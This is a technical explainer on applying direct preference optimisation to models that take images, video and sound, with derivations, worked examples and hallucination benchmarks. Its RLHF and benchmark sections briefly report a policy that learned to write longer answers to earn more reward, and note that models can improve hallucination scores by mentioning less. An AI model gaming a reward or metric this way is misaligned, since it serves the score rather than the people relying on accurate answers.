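# Direct preference optimisation for models that take images, video and audio

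## Models that take images, video and sound, and how they are trained from preferences

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers, one better and one worse. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it for models that read and write text. Within months, other researchers were applying it to multimodal models, which take an image, a video or a sound recording together with a question and mostly reply in words. The usual aim is to stop the model from reporting things that the image does not show. Much of the later research deals with problems that arise from using the text loss unchanged.

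### Encoder, connector, language model

The most common design, according to *A Survey on Post-Training of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), has three parts. An encoder turns the image into a list of vectors (rows of numbers), roughly one for each small patch of the picture. A connector converts those vectors into the format the language model uses for words. The language model receives the converted vectors and the words of the question as one sequence, and writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

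LLaVA, an open model from 2023 that is often tested in DPO research, is one of the simplest examples of this design. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) used a single matrix $W$ to connect the image encoder of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, to the language model Vicuna. The matrix converts the encoder's vectors $Z$ into the vectors $H = WZ$ that the language model receives. Many later models replace the matrix with a small two-layer network (*Do we Really Need Visual Instructions?*, 2025). In the successor model LLaVA-1.5, one image becomes 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers each, and the connector maps each to a vector of 5,120 numbers, the length of a word vector in that language model (*X-LLaVA*, 2024). The language model processes these 576 vectors alongside the word vectors of the question, although they don't correspond to actual words.

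For video, the encoder processes frames from the clip; for sound, an audio encoder takes its place. The rest of the scheme stays the same, and so does the formula for the probability of an answer. Write $m$ for the image, video or sound, $q$ for the question, $x = (m, q)$ for the two together, and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ for an answer of $T$ tokens. Then

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid m, q, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

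The symbol $\pi$ stands for the policy, the usual name for the model in training when it is treated as a probability distribution over answers. Each factor is the probability of the next token given the input and the answer's earlier tokens. The formula works for any answer, including one the model would hardly ever write itself, and it works with the wrong image in place of $m$ or with no image at all. DPO uses only these probabilities, so the exact design of the connector rarely matters for DPO.

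Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages. They first trained the matrix $W$ on 595,000 captioned images, keeping the other two parts frozen. They then trained $W$ and the language model together on 158,000 examples of instructions and good answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) still presents this two-stage recipe as the minimal template for such models. Text-only versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4 wrote the 158,000 answers from captions and lists of object positions, without receiving the images.

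### Hallucination and the language prior

In this field, a hallucination is a statement in the answer that the image, video or sound does not support. In one example from *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018), a captioning model described a photograph that contained no fork as "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork." To find out where the word came from, the researchers compared the caption with the output of two other models. A classifier that received only the image predicted bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table. A language model that received only the preceding words of the caption ranked "fork" first, ahead of "spoon" and "bowl".

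A model's language prior is what it would answer from the words alone, and the fork fits that prior much better than it fits the picture. Among the captioning models that Rohrbach and colleagues tested, those that hallucinated more also tended to make the mistakes that a text-only model would make.

Those models were small by today's standards, but large ones make the same kind of mistake. *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) measured how often models falsely reported the ten most common living-room objects, such as books, couches and remote controls. For LLaVA-1.5, the rate was 25.2% over all test images and 41.8% on images of living rooms. For GPT-4V, the strongest commercial model in the comparison, it was 8.2% and 19.4%. Presumably the models used the picture to recognise the room, then reported objects that such rooms usually contain. So a hallucination by itself does not prove that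 a model ignored its image (a later section covers the evidence on that).

Supervised fine-tuning probably makes hallucination worse. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) give two reasons in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*. First, the example answers contain hallucinations, since a text-only model wrote them. Second, whoever writes an example answer does not know what the model can make out in the image. If the answer names a detail that the encoder fails to capture, imitating it teaches the model to guess. Yu and colleagues add that this training only gives the model answers to copy and never marks one as wrong. Comparisons between answers provide that negative feedback.

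### Training from preferences before DPO

The older method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts with a supervised fine-tuned model, fits a reward model to human judgements, and then trains that fine-tuned model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. In September 2023, Sun and colleagues applied RLHF to a model that takes images, LLaVA-RLHF, which they describe as the first of its kind.

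For the judgements, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to the same image and question, and a person picks the better one. Sun and colleagues told their annotators to prefer the answer with fewer hallucinations, and the more helpful one if neither had any. They collected 10,000 such comparisons for about $3,000. The reward model is a copy of the fine-tuned model with a different last layer, so that it outputs a single number $r(x, y)$ for an input and an answer. The Bradley-Terry formula, a standard model of pairwise choices, connects these numbers to the human picks. With $y_w$ for the chosen answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one, it puts the probability of the pick at

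$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x, y_w)}}{e^{r(x, y_w)} + e^{r(x, y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being picked. If one answer's reward is higher by 1, its chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 3, its chance is 95%. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so adding 100 to both changes nothing. The derivation of DPO depends on this fact. Training the reward model means minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))$, averaged over all the pairs. This is an ordinary classification loss for predicting which of two answers the person picked.

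The last step trains the policy $\pi_\theta$ (the $\theta$ stands for its adjustable weights) to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the average reward of the answers that the policy writes. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model from which training began. It uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

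$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \log \rho(y), \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The penalty is the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for an answer and the reference model's, averaged over the answers that the policy gives. It is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability, and positive otherwise. If only two answers exist, raising one of them from 50% under the reference model to 80% under the policy gives a penalty of 0.19, while raising one from 1% to 50% gives 1.61. The penalty is therefore largest for a policy that often gives answers the reference model would hardly ever produce. This is deliberate, because the reward model learned from the fine-tuned model's answers and its scores are unreliable far away from them. The penalty also keeps the policy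 from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. The number $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight; Sun and colleagues used 0.1.

Choosing a token is a discrete step, so one cannot simply differentiate the reward through the text. The standard solution is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and PPO raises the probability of answers that did better than expected and lowers the probability of the others. Another network, the value model, predicts how well an answer will do. PPO also clips its updates, which removes the incentive to change a probability by more than a set proportion in one step. In *Aligning Large Vision-Language Models by Deep Reinforcement Learning and Direct Preference Optimization*, Nguyen, Wilson and Dalins (2025) credit clipping with keeping training stable.

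This training is demanding, and Sun and colleagues had to fit four models (policy, reference, reward and value) on each graphics processor. The reward model had the same trouble with images as the fine-tuned model and sometimes missed hallucinations. With plain RLHF, their model's score on a general test of helpfulness rose from 86.3 to 93.4, but its score on a hallucination test stayed at 1.8 out of 6. They reported that the policy had learned to write longer answers because these earned more reward. After they gave the reward model written captions of each image and added penalties for wrong and overlong answers, the hallucination score improved to 2.1.

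### What DPO removes, and when it reached images

DPO needs no reward model or value model, and the policy doesn't write new answers during training. It uses only the policy, the frozen reference model and a fixed set of preference pairs. The loss has the same form as the reward model's loss above, except that a quantity computed from the policy's and the reference model's probabilities replaces the reward; the next section derives it. Yu and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model with a variant of DPO in less than an hour on eight processors, though on only 1,400 examples. However, Nguyen and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning can use almost any reward, including a simple rule that checks the answer, whereas DPO needs explicit preferences. And because the pairs are fixed in advance, DPO doesn't test the answers the policy has started to write as it trains.

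The first use of DPO on images came in August 2023, three months after the original paper. In *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2023) had annotators mark passages in 16,000 image descriptions as accurate or inaccurate. They reused the DPO loss to make accurate passages more likely and inaccurate ones less likely, without pairing them. Human evaluators found 41% less hallucination afterwards. Preference pairs followed late in the year. In November, *Beyond Hallucinations* (2023) paired an answer free of hallucinations with a hallucinated answer to the same image and question. In December, Yu and colleagues had people rewrite the false parts of a model's answers, and *Silkie* (2023) used GPT-4V instead of people to judge answers.

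### The tests

Most claims about multimodal DPO rest on a handful of hallucination tests.

- CHAIR, from Rohrbach and colleagues, checks the objects in a description against the known contents of the photograph, for 80 types of object. CHAIR<sub>i</sub> is the share of mentioned objects that are false, and CHAIR<sub>s</sub> the share of descriptions with at least one false object. Lower is better.
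- Object HalBench makes the same count on detailed descriptions, for which Yu and colleagues use eight different prompts. Its mention-level and response-level rates correspond to CHAIR<sub>i</sub> and CHAIR<sub>s</sub>.
- MMHal-Bench, from Sun and colleagues, has 96 questions about images. GPT-4 compares each answer with a human one and rates it from 0 to 6, and a rating below 3 means that the answer contains a hallucination. Papers report the average rating (higher is better) and the hallucination rate (lower is better).
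- AMBER, by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), needs no language model as judge. It covers false objects, attributes and relations. *Attention Reallocation* (2025) lists its four scores for descriptions: CHAIR; Cover, the share of the objects in the image that the description mentions; Hal, the share of descriptions with any hallucination; and Cog, which measures how far the false objects match those a person might imagine. Higher is better for Cover, lower for the rest.
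- *HallusionBench* (2023) asks 1,129 questions about 346 figures. The answers are yes or no, and some figures come in a true and a falsified version, as *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) explains, which shows whether the model's answer changes when the picture does. The score is accuracy, so higher is better.

The CHAIR paper gives the example caption "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", which mentions three objects. The bench is not in the image, so CHAIR<sub>i</sub> is 0.33 and CHAIR<sub>s</sub> is 1.

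Length has a large effect on these numbers. The captioning models of 2018 wrote a single short sentence, and between 7.4% and 17.7% of their captions on the standard test set contained a false object. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) describes the current practice of requesting a detailed description of up to 512 tokens and counting it as one unit. *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Model via Hallucination-targeted Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports a CHAIR<sub>s</sub> of 51.2% for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 before any preference training. Longer text has more room for mistakes, so a model can improve its CHAIR scores by writing less. The Cover score helps detect this. The same LLaVA-1.5 starts at 35.1 on Hal and 51.8 on Cover, and a method that lowers both has at least partly taught the model to mention less of what is in the image.

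MMHal-Bench has a different weakness in its judge. The GPT-4 version that Sun and colleagues used could not take images, so it worked from a list of object names and the human answer. They found that it agreed with people in 94% of cases. Yu and colleagues found it unreliable, because the written annotations are incomplete, and had people count the hallucinations instead. The average rating also mixes accuracy with informativeness. In Sun and colleagues' results for the 7-billion-parameter model, RLHF raised the rating from 1.76 to 2.05, while the hallucination rate went from 67% to 68%. One point is a single answer out of 96, so these results suggest that the answers became more informative but no more truthful.

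Yes-or-no tests such as HallusionBench largely avoid the length problem. But Yu and colleagues found that results on such questions poorly predict how a model behaves in long, open-ended answers, where most hallucinations occur.

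## The loss, step by step, with an image in the input

DPO starts from the same objective as RLHF. This objective has an exact solution in theory, which Rafailov and colleagues used to write the reward in terms of the policy. The argument doesn't require the input to be text. Zou, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies*, write it with an image in the input, and the steps below include one too. As before, $m$ stands for the image, video or sound, $q$ for the question and $y$ for an answer.

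### The derivation

1. Write down the objective. For a given image and question, the task is to find the policy $\pi$ that maximises

   $$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(m, q, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid m, q) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid m, q)\big).$$

   The reward $r$ can be any function that scores answers to this question about this image.

2. Find the best policy. Multiply the reference model's probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, then divide by the total so that the results add up to one:

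   $$\pi^*(y \mid m, q) = \frac{1}{Z(m, q)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid m, q)\, e^{r(m, q, y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(m, q) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid m, q)\, e^{r(m, q, y)/\beta}.$$

   The total $Z(m, q)$ is the normalising term, also called the partition function. With these definitions, the objective in step 1 equals

   $$\beta \log Z(m, q) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid m, q) \,\|\, \pi^*(\cdot \mid m, q)\big).$$

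The first part does not depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence in the second part reaches its minimum of zero only at $\pi = \pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

3. Solve for the reward. Taking logarithms in step 2 and rearranging gives

   $$r(m, q, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid m, q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid m, q)} + \beta \log Z(m, q).$$

4. Insert this into the Bradley-Terry formula, which depends only on the difference between two rewards. The chosen and the rejected answer belong to the same image and question, so both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(m, q)$, and it cancels:

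   $$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid m, q) = \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid m, q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid m, q)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid m, q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid m, q)}\right).$$

5. Fit a policy to the recorded picks. Put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of the unknown $\pi^*$, and adjust its weights $\theta$ to make those picks as probable as possible. This means minimising

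   $$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(m, q, y_w, y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(m, q, y_w) - \hat r_\theta(m, q, y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \hat r_\theta(m, q, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid m, q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid m, q)}.$$

To illustrate steps 2 and 3, suppose the question is whether there is a fork in a picture that has none, and the only possible answers are "yes" and "no". The reference model answers "yes" with probability 0.6 and "no" with probability 0.4. The reward is 0 for "yes" and 0.1 for "no", and $\beta$ is 0.1, so $e^{r/\beta}$ is 1 for "yes" and 2.72 for "no". Multiplying these by the reference probabilities gives 0.6 and 1.087, which add up to $Z = 1.687$. The best policy therefore answers "no" with probability $1.087/1.687 = 0.644$. Step 3 recovers the reward for "no" as $0.1 \log(0.644/0.4) + 0.1 \log 1.687 = 0.048 + 0.052 = 0.1$.

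With two answers, $Z$ is easy to compute. But a model with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens has about $6 \times 10^{44}$ possible answers of just ten tokens, and $Z$ is a sum over all possible answers of every length. DPO is practical only because of the cancellation in step 4. Rafailov and colleagues show that $Z$ also cancels if people rank more than two answers, as long as all of them respond to the same input. It doesn't cancel if the two members of a pair have different images, as *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (2025) points out, and a later section deals with that case. (Papers differ in how carefully they write the term. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MDPO*, print $Z$ where step 3 has $\beta \log Z$. This makes no difference to the answer-pair loss, since either version cancels.)

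The quantity $\hat r_\theta$ in step 5 is the implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove that leaving out $Z$ does not restrict DPO to special kinds of reward, provided the reference model gives every answer a probability above zero. Any reward function then equals an implicit reward of this form plus an amount that depends only on the input. That amount affects neither the predicted picks nor the best policy. For example, a reward model might score every answer about a blurred photograph 2 points lower than it would for a sharp one. DPO's implicit reward leaves out that difference, which does not affect the choice between answers about the blurred photograph.

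The derivation shows that DPO and RLHF have the same optimum, assuming that the Bradley-Terry formula describes people's choices and that the policy can be any distribution, as step 2 allows. A real network has a limited number of weights and learns from a limited number of pairs, so the two methods can produce quite different models.

### The gradient and the weight of each pair

Training changes the weights $\theta$ in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, which is the opposite of the gradient. For the DPO loss, the gradient is

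$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(m, q, y_l) - \hat r_\theta(m, q, y_w)\big)\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid m, q) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid m, q)\big)\Big].$$

The last bracket contains two opposite pushes, one that raises the probability of the chosen answer and one that lowers the probability of the rejected answer. The factor $\sigma(\cdot)$ in front is the weight of the pair. It equals the probability that the current implicit rewards assign to the wrong pick. Call the chosen answer's implicit reward minus the rejected answer's the margin. At a margin of 0 the weight is 0.5. At −2, where the implicit rewards clearly favour the wrong answer, it is 0.88, and at +2 it is 0.12. At +5 it is below 0.01 and the pair has almost no further influence. (The appendix of the original paper prints the two rewards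 in this factor the wrong way round, while its main text has the correct order.)

The reference model's probabilities are constants, so they contribute nothing to the last bracket and affect the gradient only through the weight. If the policy starts training as an exact copy of the reference model, every implicit reward is initially 0 and every pair has a weight of 0.5, whichever answer the model is more likely to write.

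Rafailov and colleagues also tested what happens without the weight. Their "unlikelihood" baseline raises the log-probability of chosen answers and lowers that of rejected ones, always at full strength. When trained to summarise forum posts, the model wrote the word "when" over and over. They attribute this to the unconstrained lowering of probabilities. The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so training can always reduce this loss further by making rejected answers less likely, even if that damages the rest of the model's language. In DPO, the weight on a pair shrinks as its margin grows, but it never reaches zero, and the loss depends only on the difference between the two answers.

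### A worked example

Take the photograph of broccoli without a fork from the previous section. The chosen answer describes the food, and the rejected answer adds a fork. Let $\beta$ be 0.1, and suppose that the two models give the answers these log-probabilities:

| Answer | Reference model | Policy | Log-ratio | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen (no fork) | −40 | −37 | +3 | +0.3 |
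| Rejected (fork) | −38 | −41 | −3 | −0.3 |

A log-probability of −40 corresponds to a probability of about $4 \times 10^{-18}$. This is normal for a 40-token answer, because it works out to an average probability of 37% per token.

Before training, the policy gave each answer the same probability as the reference model did. Both log-ratios and the margin were therefore 0, and the loss was $-\log \sigma(0) = \log 2 = 0.693$. The reference model was about seven times as likely to write the answer with the fork as the other answer ($e^2 = 7.4$), but this had no effect on the starting loss. After some training, the policy has the values in the table. The margin is $0.3 - (-0.3) = 0.6$, and $\sigma(0.6)$ is 0.646. The loss has fallen to $-\log 0.646 = 0.437$, and the pair's weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.354.

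The policy is now about 55 times ($e^4$) as likely to write the chosen answer as the rejected one. Yet the loss assigns only a 65% probability to a person picking the chosen answer. That probability depends on how much the odds between the two answers have changed from the reference model, scaled down by $\beta$. Training multiplied the odds by $e^6$, or about 400, and $\beta = 0.1$ reduces this to a factor of $e^{0.6}$, or about 1.8. A later section covers the choice of $\beta$.

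The loss can improve while the policy remains more likely to write the rejected answer. If the policy's log-probabilities were −39.5 and −38.5, the margin would be 0.1 and the loss 0.644, a slight improvement, but the policy would still be 2.7 times as likely to write the answer with the fork. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual for an open-source implementation, lists an "accuracy" among the metrics recorded during training. This accuracy is the share of pairs in which the chosen answer has the higher implicit reward. The pair above would count as correct, so an accuracy of 90% doesn't mean that the model is more likely to write the better answer in 90% of the pairs.

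If the log-probabilities were −43 and −47, the log-ratios would be −3 and −9. The margin would still be 0.6 and the loss 0.437, even though the chosen answer would be 20 times less likely than before training. This happens in practice, and a later section explains why.

### What the image changes, and what it doesn't

The formula for the loss is the same as for text, with $m$ added to the input. Song, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT*, for instance, use exactly the loss from step 5. The image matters only as a condition. It influences the probability of every answer token, but the model never predicts the image itself, and the image's vectors have no probabilities of their own in the loss. The log-ratio is therefore a sum over the tokens of the answer alone:

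$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid m, q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid m, q)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid m, q, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid m, q, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})}.$$

For a LLaVA-1.5 answer of 40 tokens, the loss contains terms for those 40 tokens but none for the 576 image vectors or the question's tokens. Some newer models write out a chain of reasoning before their final answer. *Reasoning Matters* (2026) treats the chain and the final answer together as the response $y$, so in standard DPO the loss also has terms for the reasoning tokens.

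Because the log-ratio is a sum over tokens, implicit rewards grow with the length of the answer, as Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ACPO*. If the policy's log-probability is 0.1 higher than the reference model's for every token, which makes each token about 10% more likely, the log-ratio is 2 for a 20-token answer and 20 for a 200-token answer.

Any opening that the two answers share cancels out. If both begin with "The photograph shows a plate of", the terms for these tokens are identical in the chosen and rejected sums, so they drop out of both the loss and the gradient. After the first difference, even a word that appears in both answers generally has different probabilities, because it follows different text. For pairs that differ in a single detail, the loss therefore covers that detail and everything after it.

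For each pair, a training step uses four scores, which are the log-probabilities of the chosen and the rejected answer under both the policy and the reference model. The input includes the image and the question each time. A single pass through the network gives the probabilities of all the tokens in an existing answer. Only the policy's passes require gradients. The reference model and the pairs normally stay fixed, so one can compute the reference model's scores before training starts. Hugging Face's implementation offers this option, which saves the memory that the reference model would otherwise occupy.

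The same implementation cuts sequences to 1,024 tokens by default, and one LLaVA-1.5 image would take up 576 of them. Training can fail with an error if the cut removes part of an image, so Hugging Face recommends switching the limit off for models that take images.

### Freezing the image encoder

The loss does not specify which parts of the model to train, and the encoder often stays frozen. Alibaba froze the image encoder of Qwen2.5-VL, an openly available family of models, during both supervised fine-tuning and DPO, according to the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025). The developers used images, video and text for the fine-tuning, but only images and text for DPO. (For a pair without an image, $m$ is simply left out of the formula.) *HEED* (2026) also keeps the encoder frozen. It applies DPO to about 150,000 pairs with $\beta = 0.1$ and trains low-rank adapters, small additional matrices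 that modify a network's existing weights, in every other part of the model. Huang and colleagues froze the connector as well and trained only the language model, to preserve what the model had already learned about images.

If the encoder and the connector are frozen, the language model receives the same image vectors in the policy and in the reference model. DPO can then change how the language model uses those vectors, but it can't add a detail that the encoder didn't capture.

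If the encoder is not frozen, the gradient passes back through the image vectors and changes the encoder too. Song and colleagues trained all parts of their models, comparing DPO with supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers, using the same number of examples. They then detached the encoders and tested them separately. In one comparison, a simple classifier using the encoder's output was 1.83 percentage points more accurate at recognising objects in photographs after DPO than after fine-tuning. They also found that the largest gradients with DPO came mostly from the parts of an image relevant to the question, whereas with fine-tuning they were more scattered.

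One example from Song and colleagues asks whether there are curtains on a window. Both answers open with the same words and say yes, but then one describes a floral pattern and the other says the curtains are white. Song and colleagues suggest that the contrast between the answers makes the gradient more focused. This explanation fits the DPO loss, where the shared opening cancels and the whole gradient comes from the words about the curtains' pattern or colour and the words after them. Fine-tuning also trains the model on the opening.

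These results show that DPO can improve an encoder, but not how much is lost by freezing it, since both methods trained the encoder. DPO also had the advantage of the rejected answers, which fine-tuning did not use. In a further test, Song and colleagues attached the encoders to a new language model and kept them frozen. The average score on questions about images was 52.4 with the original SigLIP 2 encoder, 54.6 with one that had already gone through instruction training and supervised fine-tuning with another language model, and 55.6 when DPO had replaced the supervised fine-tuning. Most of the gain therefore came from training the encoder with a language model, and about one point came from using DPO instead of supervised fine-tuning. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) reports that experiments outside DPO on whether to freeze the encoder have had mixed results. Freezing seems to be a reasonable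 default, but the loss gives no theoretical reason for it.

### Why diffusion models need another derivation

All of this requires the exact probability of an answer, which a model that writes one token at a time can supply. Many generators of images and sound instead use diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it over many steps. A vast number of paths can lead to the same image, and its probability depends on all of them. *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision* (2025) gives this as the reason one cannot compute the log-ratio directly. Diffusion-DPO, by Wallace and colleagues, defines the reward over whole paths and then minimises an upper bound on the resulting loss, which one can estimate from individual steps. Majumder, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Tango 2*, applied it to a model that generates sound from text.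 Their loss replaces the four log-probabilities with four squared errors, which measure how well the policy and the reference model predict the noise added to the better and to the worse recording. The policy does well on a pair if it improves on the reference model's predictions more for the better recording than for the worse one. They set $\beta$ to 2,000, which is not comparable with the 0.1 common for text because it multiplies a different quantity. The difficulty comes from diffusion rather than from images or sound as such. *LLaDA2.0* (2025) describes a diffusion model that writes text, and its developers also had to replace the exact log-probabilities in DPO, using estimates of a lower bound. A model that generates an image one token at a time can use the original loss.

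## The reference model

For each pair, the reference model contributes a single number to the DPO loss. Let $\Delta$ be a model's log-odds between the two answers, which is the log-probability of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one:

$$\Delta_\theta = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m, q)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid m, q)}, \qquad \Delta_{\mathrm{ref}} = \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid m, q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid m, q)}.$$

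The loss for the pair is then $-\log \sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)$. In the broccoli photograph example, $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is −2 and the policy reaches $\Delta_\theta = 4$ after some training, so its log-odds have risen by 6.

Subtracting the reference model's log-probability from the policy's measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. Raw log-probabilities depend on much besides quality, above all on length. If tokens have an average probability of 37%, a 20-token answer has a log-probability of −20 and a 200-token description has one of −200. A loss based on raw log-probabilities would begin with a gap of 180 in favour of the short answer, even if the annotators preferred the long one. Rare words also lower the log-probability. An answer that correctly calls a bird a hoopoe is less likely than one that just calls it a bird, partly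 because "hoopoe" is rare. At the start of training, these differences are the same in the policy and the reference model, so they cancel.

### Where it comes from

Rafailov and colleagues use the supervised fine-tuned model as the reference model because they assume it generated the answers in the preference pairs. When the model that generated the answers is unavailable, as it may be for people who reuse a public dataset, they fine-tune a model on the chosen answers and use that as the reference model, which reduces the mismatch between the two.

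Multimodal datasets often also break the assumption when a person or a stronger model corrects the answers, because the chosen answer may then be one that the reference model would hardly ever write. The main dispute about reference models in multimodal training is whether DPO can still learn from such an answer.

### What it costs with long inputs

With a long video, the two reference passes for each pair require a lot of computation. *LongVPO* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses InternVL2.5, an open model in which 32 video frames take up about 8,192 tokens. At that rate, 128 frames take up about 33,000, compared with 576 for an image in LLaVA-1.5. As a rule of thumb, computing gradients takes twice as many operations as the forward pass, so the two reference passes make up about a quarter of the computation. The reference model also takes up memory, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic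 AI* (2026) puts at 70 to 140 gigabytes for a 70-billion-parameter model, or one or two bytes per parameter.

Computing the reference scores in advance requires storing only two numbers per pair, however long the video is. It saves memory, and it also saves computation if training goes through the data more than once. With four rounds, for example, it avoids three quarters of the reference passes. But the scores are valid only for the exact inputs that produced them, so a method that randomly masks or crops images during training needs new scores each time.

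If training changes only a low-rank adapter, a third option is to use one copy of the model as both policy and reference model. The adapter adds a matrix product $BA$ to an original weight matrix $W$, so switching it off leaves $W$. The reference passes are still necessary. Switching the adapter off gives the right reference model only if the adapter was new when DPO began. If an earlier fine-tuning stage trained the same adapter, switching it off recovers the model from before that stage. In that case, one has to merge the earlier adapter into $W$ before DPO or keep a saved copy of it for the reference passes.

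### Answers that the reference model almost never gives

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, call an answer on-policy if the reference model gives it a probability above some small threshold $\epsilon$, and off-policy otherwise. They argue that DPO can "never" learn a chosen answer that is strictly off-policy. Their reason is that the KL divergence contains the term $\pi_\theta \log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ for each answer. If $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ approaches zero while $\pi_\theta$ stays above zero, the penalty grows without limit, so the best policy gives such an answer no probability. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *P²-DPO*, repeat the argument and call learning these answers "mathematically impossible".

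This is correct for a probability of exactly zero, but a language model never assigns one. It computes token probabilities with a formula (the softmax) whose results are always positive, so every answer has some probability. A low value for a whole answer isn't unusual either, as the $4 \times 10^{-18}$ in the earlier 40-token example shows. A fixed threshold on whole answers would therefore mostly separate short ones from long ones. (For their measurements, Yang and colleagues average over the tokens, which avoids this.)

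When the reference model gives an answer a small but nonzero probability, the penalty is finite, and a clear preference can outweigh it without being extreme. Suppose the reference model gives the right one-word answer once in a million times, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The formula for the best policy multiplies the odds of an answer by $e^{10}$ for each point of reward lead over the alternatives, so a lead of 1.38 raises the right answer's probability to 50%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that lead means that people pick the right answer 80% of the time.

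The argument also assumes that DPO enforces the KL penalty, which it does only indirectly. The loss compares the policy with the reference model only on the recorded answers. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, prove that if the data don't cover all the answers a policy might give, a policy trained with DPO can have an infinite KL divergence from the reference model. RLHF limits the divergence because it measures the penalty on answers the policy writes. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) likewise finds that, even with unlimited data, the DPO loss doesn't determine the probabilities of answers outside the data. The reference model therefore restrains a DPO policy less than the argument assumes. Song, Swamy and colleagues add an explicit KL penalty on newly written answers. On summaries of forum posts, this beat plain DPO with GPT-4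 as the judge and left the policy closer to the reference model.

Yang and colleagues' second argument concerns the gradient. They argue that one step raises the log-probability of the rare chosen answer and makes its implicit reward large, so the pair's weight falls from its initial 0.5 towards zero while the answer is still too unlikely for the policy to write it. Zhang and colleagues reach the same conclusion by letting $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ go to zero in the implicit reward, which then becomes infinite. But the log-ratio starts at 0 however rare the answer is, and the weight falls only as far as the policy has moved from the reference.

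How far the policy can move from the reference model before a pair's weight becomes small depends on the kind of answer. Suppose the reference model gives a 40-token correction a log-probability of −120, or about 5% per token, and training raises this to −100 while the rejected answer's log-probability stays the same. The correction is now almost 500 million times as likely as before. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is 2 and the pair's weight has dropped to 0.12. But the average probability per token is still only about 8%, compared with 37% for an ordinary answer, so the policy will practically never write the correction, and it is fair to say that answers like this are "hardly ever learned".

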